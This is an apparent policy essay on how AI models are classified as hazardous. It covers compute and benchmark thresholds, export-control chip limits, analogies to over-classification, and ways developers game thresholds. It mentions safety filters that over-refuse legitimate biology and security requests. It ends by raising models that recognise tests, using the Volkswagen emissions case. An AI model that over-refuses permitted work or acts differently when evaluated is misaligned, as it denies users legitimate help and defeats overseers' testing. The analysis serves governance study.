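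Compute thresholds can also capture models that aren't very capable, which is less alarming than missing capable ones but still a problem. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a mediocre model, the EU lets it argue that the model lacks the abilities the law is meant to cover. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The EU's threshold is therefore a presumption that evidence can overturn in either direction. California's definition has no such procedure, so it includes only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of how capable they are.

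### What became of the 2024 debate

Most of these objections are old. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable to support a fixed limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who work on AI governance, replied that compute was still the best first filter if regulators used it to decide which models to examine and other evidence to decide what to do about them.

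Expert opinion has since moved towards the second position while accepting most of the first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, advised against using training compute alone. It cited rapid gains in efficiency, large differences between kinds of model, and the fact that compute does not reflect how a model is distributed. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot govern what happens after training.

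The laws have changed less than opinions about compute thresholds. California added a revenue test to the compute test, and New York later copied it, but neither added a test of capability. The EU has debated its threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note put a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. The Commission had not committed to an update as of April, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in September.

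The critics were right about how quickly the threshold would drift away from capability. The defenders' best point still stands, because nobody has proposed another measure that a regulator could use before a model exists. But a threshold used as a first filter misses every model below it, and distillation and cheaper training put more of the models worth examining there.

### Size and rank

Besides compute, China's draft export controls use thresholds for size (at least 2 trillion weights) and rank (in the world's top ten). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which 荣 ranks in the top ten, has 1.6 trillion weights, so the size threshold alone would not cover it.

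LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released with open weights in June 2026, also has 1.6 trillion weights. Two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training. Trivium China (2026) reports that Meituan used a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If each chip could do 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and averaged 40% of that (invented figures), the cluster would perform 6 × 10¹⁸ a second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months but only about 3 × 10²⁵ in two months, and the model would have 1.6 trillion weights either way.

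A threshold based on rank would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro if its weights weren't already public, because rank depends on what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. But rank gives only an order, so the tenth model might be almost as good as the first or far behind it.

### Tests that run out

A benchmark comes closer to measuring capability, but it can't distinguish between models that reach its maximum score. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview still scored differently on the simulated network TLO, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the much harder Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs.

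With 12 successes in 12 runs, the Clopper–Pearson 95% interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%. A later model could get the same score and be much more reliable. It could also be able to break into far better defended networks, which neither the score nor the interval measures.

Benchmarks therefore define hazard categories more consistently over time than compute thresholds do. In 2030, completing TLO will still show that a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a particular undefended network. It won't distinguish one strong model from another by then, but a saturated test can still mark the bottom of a category, and testers can add a harder one above it. Models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, however, become more capable each year, because developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations.

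The harder test also has to measure the right capability. Anterola and colleagues call TLO the best public proxy for the many-step attacks that developers' thresholds describe, but they don't treat it as a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. Old tests can also leak into training data, which OpenAI suspected had happened when GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench.

### How a limit ages

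The United States has been through this before with fast computers. In the 1990s it required licences for powerful machines partly because they could help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The limit was in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. For civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, presidents announced these limits:

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
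|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Almost all of the increase came in the last two and a half years, as ordinary machines caught up with it. Military buyers had faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, and in 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that the US government classed its new desktop computer as a supercomputer. In 2006 the Commerce Department also replaced the unit, because MTOPS had become a poor guide to what modern machines could do.

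A computer of 10,000 MTOPS was as useful for designing a bomb in 2002 as in 1995, but the government raised the limit because such machines had become too common to control and because American companies wanted to sell them.

Compute thresholds for AI will probably need revising faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the compute used to train the largest models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold set at the level of the largest training run in 2023 would be less than 2% of the largest run in 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the EU's threshold within a few years, although those drafting the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its chapter on systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory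 threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

For its present purpose, the EU should probably raise its threshold, because the Act is concerned with abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and those models keep improving. A threshold for hazard would have to fall over time. If a developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to train a model that could help a novice with a pathogen, and needs a tenth of that now, the threshold would have to drop to 10²⁴ FLOP to cover the same danger.

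LawAI, a legal research group, warns that a compute threshold can cover both too much and too little. No single number can fix both errors, because raising the threshold would exempt some dangerous models along with harmless large ones, and lowering it would cover hundreds of models that nobody has reason to fear. LawAI also expects legislators to omit a way to update the threshold unless someone pushes for it. California's annual review only partly solves this, since a state department recommends changes but the legislature still has to act.

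### How long does a restriction keep an ability scarce?

Restricting one closed model is much less useful once anyone can download another with the same abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmarks that on 3 December the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones on public sale. The gap is wider for hacking. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

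Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If Epoch's figure holds for it, an open model should reach similar hacking ability between early December 2026 and early January 2027. Even a permanent ban on Mythos 5 would then have kept that ability off the open market for only six or seven months. The actual controls lasted 18 days, about a tenth of that time.

Competition between developers of closed models may shorten the period further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 86 days after Mythos 5, though with safeguards that block most hacking requests from ordinary users.

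The estimate is rough because an open model can match a closed one on benchmarks and still be worse at long, untidy jobs. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, so open models' lag behind the best existing model is longer than either figure. If open developers learn partly from closed models' answers, cutting off access would slow them down, and the ability would stay scarce for longer than the current lag implies.

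A six-month delay can give a software company with early access to a strong model time to find and patch many of its own flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic's trusted partners were doing roughly this with Mythos 5. The same delay helps much less in biology, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than six months.

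## What happens when too much is classified as hazardous?

A six-month restriction gives defenders time to prepare for a dangerous model, but if the model is harmless, the restriction delays its users without protecting anyone. Officials and developers can restrict too much or too little, but they often have stronger personal reasons to restrict too much.

### Why classifiers play safe

Suppose an official deciding whether to restrict a model thinks the chance that it is dangerous is p. Suppose also that missing a dangerous model would harm society ten times as much as restricting a harmless one. The official should then restrict the model if 10 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

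Suppose the official would personally suffer a hundred times more for missing a dangerous model than for restricting a harmless one. The cut-off falls to 1/101, or about 1%. The official will then also restrict models whose probability of being dangerous is between 1% and 9%, which society would be better off leaving unrestricted. These numbers are invented, but the blame may well be this lopsided, because the news covers disasters but not delayed research projects.

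Testing can't remove all doubt, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Whoever signs a decision to lower an old classification also takes a risk that they would avoid by leaving it alone.

### Most of the flagged models can be harmless

Even an unbiased regulator would restrict many harmless models if hazardous ones were rare. If 10 of 200 models are hazardous, a test that catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 19 harmless models and at most 10 hazardous ones.

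- The test flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 hazardous models on average.
- It also flags 190 × 0.10 = 19 harmless ones.
- Of the 28.5 flagged models, 19 are harmless, which is two-thirds.

The harmless share of flagged models is high because harmless models outnumber hazardous ones 19 to 1, not because the test is faulty. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged models, would leave about 9 hazardous and 1.9 harmless ones. This would reduce the harmless share to about 17%, but about one of the ten hazardous models would now go undetected. The improvement would be smaller if both tests tended to make the same mistakes, as two sets of similar questions probably would.

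How much the 19 false alarms matter depends on what follows from the flag. Four older systems give some idea.

### Government secrecy

US officials mark documents Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do. Elizabeth Goitein told a Senate committee (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023) that people who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, but nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Penalties for over-classification have existed on paper since the Nixon administration, but agencies have no regular way to find out who is doing it. In *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, published in The Bulwark, a former intelligence officer admits to having disciplined subordinates who mishandled documents, even by accident, but never any who over-classified them.

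Classifying too much can produce silly results. The Navy kept a wartime report on shark attacks classified until 1958, although the report included a 1916 article from a museum magazine. A diplomat's description of a typical wedding in Dagestan was classified as Confidential.

It is harder to say how common overclassification is. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-57*, experts think that officials could safely publish 50% to 90% of classified material, and the classification system costs more than $18 billion a year. The range comes from the impressions of experienced insiders rather than an audit of randomly chosen documents, and the $18 billion includes the cost of protecting real secrets.

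In the 2017 financial year, officials made a little over 50,000 original decisions to classify something and nearly 50 million "derivative" ones, in which somebody reuses classified information and copies its marking. That is nearly a thousand derivative decisions for each original one, so one excessive marking can be copied many times. If an AI model's derivatives inherited its hazard category, mistakes would spread in the same way.

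Secrecy rules set a default of ten years before a document is declassified, but there have been several years when officials chose 25 years more often than ten or less. Declassification is supposed to be automatic at 25 years, but Goitein explains that several agencies insist on reviewing the documents first, and that hundreds of millions of pages are now waiting for review.

Some of the harm from overclassification comes from the duty to withhold information. The 9/11 Commission found that excessive secrecy had made it harder for agencies to combine what they knew before the attacks. But the lack of a working process for removing classifications seems to be the bigger problem, because each year's mistakes remain in place and add to those from earlier years.

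### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business can leave out the warning if the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, the exposure must cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

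However, the business has to prove that the exposure is that low. If it can't, it may owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private groups can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. An unnecessary warning costs almost nothing, so many companies print one without measuring the exposure. Californians see these warnings in car parks, hotels and furniture shops, usually with no indication of the dose.

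Coffee was the best-known example. Roasting the beans produces acrylamide, which causes cancer in laboratory animals. A private group sued coffee sellers in 2010, and in 2018 a judge ruled that the companies had failed to prove that they qualified for an exemption. The state exempted coffee in 2019.

The law has probably also done some good. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 people from manufacturers and retailers, and most said the law had prompted their companies to change ingredients. The sample is small and the people were describing their own employers, but their account is plausible because a company that removes a chemical no longer has to warn about it.

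Classifying too much as hazardous is a problem mainly because it makes the label uninformative. When harmless and dangerous products carry much the same warning, shoppers can't use it to tell them apart. Putting a hazard label on every AI model that might conceivably help a criminal would have a similar effect.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

The US select agent rules impose heavy duties on work with listed organisms and toxins, and Congress tightened them in 2002. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes a study of what happened to research on two of the organisms. The researchers counted papers per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list.

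| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The cost of a paper rose for anthrax, Ebola and *Klebsiella*. It rose about 3.7 times as much for anthrax as for *Klebsiella*, and 1.5 times as much for Ebola.

The rules don't fully explain these figures. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research being done, and some kinds, such as animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, are expensive with or without the list. Biodefence funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and a sudden increase can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar. The total number of papers on the two listed organisms went up. Morse helped to lead the committee that designed the original rules, so he isn't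 neutral, but the objections are sound.

Surveyed in 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers still thought the government should regulate these organisms.

The listing itself was widely accepted, but the duties that came with it caused harm. The 2005 rules applied the same controls to every listed organism, regardless of how suitable it was as a weapon. After a presidential order in 2010, a federal panel chose 13 agents for a new top tier with stricter security. This made the scheme less uniform, but adding requirements for those 13 did not by itself reduce the burden on people working with the other agents.

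### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States once licensed strong encryption software for export as if it were a weapon. Companies could much more easily sell weaker versions abroad, typically with a 40-bit key, which has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 a French student found one such key in about eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. American customers could buy software with a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

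The government had a serious reason for the controls. Its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, though outsiders can't measure how much the controls helped them. The harm to everyone else outlasted the policy, because weak "export-grade" options stayed in web software after Washington dropped most of the controls in 2000. When researchers scanned the internet in 2015, about 8% of the million most popular web domains still accepted these options, and an attacker could trick an up-to-date browser into using one.

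The licence requirement also stopped people from publishing research. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption method he called Snuffle. According to an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it.

The harm came from the duty attached to the classification. A label reading "strong encryption" would have caused no harm by itself, and might have helped sales. There was a way out of the duty, but it came too late, because engineers had already built weak encryption into products that nobody went back to fix.

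### Signs of the same problem in AI

Safeguards on AI models already block some legitimate work. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. An early version refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Refusing an extra 0.38% of conversations is a good result, but this average can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of conversations concern biology and all the extra refusals fall on them. The filter would then cause refusals in 38% of biology conversations, while the average user would notice nothing.

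The effect on security work is larger. GPT-6 Astra's ordinary safeguards block nearly all the requests for demonstration exploits that the model would complete for OpenAI's vetted customers. Attackers want such exploits, but so do defenders, who often have to prove to a software company that a flaw is real. OpenAI's figures don't show how many of the blocked requests are legitimate, but most of them are if attackers are as rare among the people asking as hazardous models are in the earlier example.

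Vetting is a reasonable way to reduce this burden, and it works well for a security team at a large bank. A student, or an unpaid volunteer who maintains widely used software, may find it harder to qualify. Access to a service also doesn't help somebody who needs the weights, for example to test whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

So far, there are more predictions of harm to open-weight research than measurements of it. In July 2026, after talk of US limits on Chinese open models, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open weights. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that most of the industry supported the letter. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argued that holding back open models would damage the wider AI industry. They may be right, but both sides have a stake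 in the issue, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic has never released one.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position that fits the older evidence better. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should undergo the same risk assessments as closed models. An assessment imposes little burden compared with a ban. Experience with pathogens also suggests that researchers will accept a classification if the duties attached to it are proportionate.

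### When playing safe makes sense

All this evidence concerns the harm done by unnecessary restrictions, but a missed hazard can do far more harm. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that acting after the disaster would be too late for an AI system that escapes human control.

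The argument for precaution is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. A developer that withholds a harmless model's weights can still publish them three months later, but one that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get them back. Precaution is therefore easy to defend as a first response, as when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protection before it had proof that the model was dangerous.

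Precautionary classification is much harder to defend if nobody follows up with a closer examination. In the earlier example, suppose that this examination takes three months and clears the 19 harmless models. The false alarms then delay each model by three months, or 57 months in total. Without the examination, they cause 19 model-years of lost use every year. The value of a precautionary class therefore depends on the arrangements for ending it, and governments have been much better at creating such classes than at ending them.

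### Expiry dates and appeals

The simplest arrangement is an expiry date. As the secrecy rules show, this can fail if officials have to review a file before its secrecy expires, because a shortage of reviewers then keeps the file secret. It works better if the restriction lapses unless somebody renews it and gives reasons.

For AI, this default suits hosted models, since a developer can withdraw access if the decision turns out badly. It is too risky for highly capable weights, because one missed deadline could allow a release that can't be reversed. For those weights, the restriction could stay in place while the regulator is required to decide by a fixed date, and a court could enforce that deadline.

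A developer also needs a way to challenge a class before it expires. The law requires a review of the select agent list every two years, but even a working procedure can be slow. In the latest review, the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, asked for views in March 2020 on removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, bison and pigs. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) removed them, effective January 2025.

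On the proposed rule, 55 comments supported removing at least one *Brucella* species from the list and two opposed it. The disease is rarely fatal in people, antibiotics can treat it, and the bacteria would make a poor weapon. The listing was also hindering vaccine research, and APHIS (2024) expected the change to "greatly advance" work on vaccines and diagnostics. Some precautions remain after the change, since laboratories should still handle *Brucella* at BSL-3.

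Nearly five years is a long time for cattle researchers to wait, and it would be far too long for AI, where a leading model may be ordinary within a year. But two features of the procedure are worth copying. First, since 2018 the law has required officials to consider whether a listing harms research and whether that harm substantially outweighs the risk of leaving the organism off. Second, a review can tighten rules as well as relax them, and this one also moved Nipah virus into the strictest tier.

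Appeals need deadlines, with consequences for missing them. ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the final appeals panel for US secrecy decisions has more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency missed its own deadline. Under new guidance from August 2026, the panel will look for cases that can settle many similar ones. It can also vote to send undecided cases back to the agencies, possibly to the same people who caused the delay.

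Settling cases in groups would be very useful for AI models. If a regulator moved a popular open model to a lower category, the decision could also cover thousands of models derived from it, without separate appeals.

Research exemptions can reduce the damage in the meantime. The select agent programme exempts certain weakened strains, and an AI scheme could exempt small or deliberately limited versions of a restricted model. Researchers who need the full weights could work with them in a secure facility. Approval decisions also need a deadline, because neither measure helps much if approval takes longer than the research.

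### Are weights speech?

In the United States, free-speech law may require some of these protections. If model weights count as speech, a rule that makes developers get a licence before publishing them is a "prior restraint", which courts treat with great suspicion.

Bernstein's case is the closest precedent. He sued over Snuffle, and a federal court held in 1996 that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals court later distinguished source code from object code, the version a computer runs, because object code instructs a machine and isn't a way for people to communicate. Mark and Scher caution that the case isn't binding precedent and that the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

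Some people think weights resemble object code more than source code, which programmers read and discuss. Nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one, and even specialists can't explain most of what the numbers do. On this view, the training algorithms, which people write and teach in universities, are more likely to have First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights would target what they do instead of what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

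Another essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and exist to produce more of it. The government would then have to meet the strictest legal test before restricting them.

The comparison with object code seems more convincing for a rule based on a model's ability to break into networks than for one based on what a model is willing to write about, which comes close to regulating opinions. A hazard classification would be easier to defend legally if it relied only on measured abilities. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic about the government's position and concludes that recent rulings have left it little room to regulate open-weight models.

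Classifying research papers would be harder still. To block a publication in advance, the government must show that releasing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a court stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher doubt that a prediction about future AI would meet this standard without hard evidence.

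A licensing scheme for weights can get by with less proof if it has four safeguards, which come largely from a 1965 case about film censorship:

1. clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
2. prompt decisions
3. access to a court
4. a duty on the government to justify a refusal

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would be sensible even if weights are not speech, because clear standards and a duty to give reasons would counteract officials' incentive to be overly cautious, and prompt decisions would limit the harm from a false alarm.

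The current US approach falls short of the first safeguard. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models as a licensing system in all but name. In October the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, so a developer that thought its model had been wrongly included would have had no published standard to cite.

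## How can a classification be gamed?

A developer that dislikes its model's class can appeal, or it can change the product, the test or the rule until a milder class applies. Much of this is legal. A classification scheme has to handle both permitted changes, such as trimming a product to fit under a published limit, and cheating, such as hiding a test result.

### Chips built to fit the limit

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16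 = 4,992.

Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100, about a month later. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. A memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) describes both chips as tailor-made for China, with the same peak performance as the originals but less link bandwidth. Intel later did much the same with its Gaudi 2 chip, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800*.

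| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | TPP per mm² | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

The slower link was a handicap, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers could work around it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS, the US export-control agency, came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

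BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers small modern chips, which a company could otherwise sell in large numbers in place of a large chip. For example, a 250 mm² chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 8, so it would need a licence even though its TPP is below 4,800.

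BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limits. BIS gave companies until 16 November to comply, but the government applied the rule to Nvidia's A800, H800 and three other chips on 23 October, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports. Rhodium Group, a research firm, credits BIS with recognising that its first thresholds were imperfect and substantially revising them within about a year.

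Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370. For a chip of its density, the notification requirement started at 2,400. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The 2023 rule covered neither memory speed nor link speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, in terms that covered both speeds. It agreed to license sales again a few months later.

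Nvidia broke no rule. BIS had published exact thresholds, so a company could plan a product and work out how much performance to remove. The 2023 rule revised the metric and closed the gap that had allowed the A800 and H800, but the revision took a year, and the next product was again just under a threshold.

### Staying just below a threshold

Economists call this pattern bunching, and it also occurs outside the chip market. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and finds a sharp drop in the number of firms at exactly 50 employees, with a cluster just below.

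Some of those firms may have kept growing. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the headcounts that firms declare with payroll records in *Do French Companies Under-Report their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?* and found that the gap at 50 employees was much smaller in the payroll records. This suggests that some firms misreported their size, while others did limit their growth. A regulator that relies on developers' own compute figures could face the same uncertainty.

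A developer could easily stay below a compute threshold by training on slightly less data. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 25 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Cutting the training data by 6%, to 23.5 trillion tokens, would lower the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and would probably make the model only slightly less capable. No developer is publicly known to have done this deliberately. The duties above the EU threshold may so far be too light to make avoiding them worth training a weaker model.

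Splitting a training run or renaming a model is even easier. A developer could stop training just under a limit, release the result, then continue training and call the next release a new model. A control that names a product, as the US letter of June 2026 did, encourages the developer to rename it.

### Choosing the test

A developer that runs its own tests can also influence the score by choosing which run to report. If a model's true ability is exactly at a threshold and its results vary evenly around it, one run has a 50% chance of falling below the threshold. With five runs, the chance that at least one falls below is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. A developer that reports only the lowest score could therefore put almost any borderline model in the milder class.

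The nearest documented example involves a company that wanted a higher score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Under China's draft top-ten test, a developer near the cut-off would instead have a reason to enter its weaker versions, to stay out of the top ten.

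Testing can be weak even when nobody chooses between results. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are known to judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

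METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. One miscounted answer is a small mistake and doesn't show bad faith, but it favoured the company, and readers of the original report couldn't have found it.

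### Rewriting the rule

Developers can also change their thresholds as their models approach them. The most disputed case is Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which the company split into two levels in March 2025. The lower level covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and reaching it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks. In February 2026, when Anthropic was struggling to rule out this level for Opus 4.6, version 3.0 of its policy removed it and kept only the higher one, which covered a dramatic acceleration of progress. The company had revised the threshold again by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

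Version 3.0 also dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let the company weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They criticise Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firmer than that, but on balance prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

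Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, listed the rewrite among several ways he thought Anthropic had failed to live up to its principles. He also objected that the company had written a weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on models it uses internally. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility. He conceded other mistakes on Calvin's list but argued that Anthropic had made greater sacrifices for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53 and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

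One of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, as Williams and Freund explain, is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause. Lighter duties should make classification more honest. Anthropic's later declaration, in November 2026, that it had met the research threshold fits this argument. By then the declaration mainly committed the company to pursue goals in a safety roadmap that it describes as "no hard commitments", so the classification may have become more honest partly because it had smaller consequences.

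OpenAI has had a similar dispute. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity without adding certain safeguards against misalignment. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. A company that decides what its own ambiguous rule means after finishing a model can choose a reading that the model satisfies, though OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start.

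Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts triggers that are weaker or harder to check, others come under pressure to match it.

### Who decides that a threshold has been reached?

METR's later reviews show how much room for judgement remains even with outsiders involved. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

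METR separately estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that it seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Depending on which end of METR's range they used, someone could honestly say that the threshold had or had not been crossed.

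Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company declared the threshold met in its securities filing a day later. The two statements are compatible, as Zinner argues, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. But a company that can choose between judging a model and judging a trend has some control over when its duties begin.

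METR's October review of another part of the August report, on misaligned models, was harsher about the evidence. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it and did neither.

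### Models that recognise a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced emissions until the test ended. The cars passed in the laboratory, but when researchers at West Virginia University drove them on ordinary roads, they measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit.

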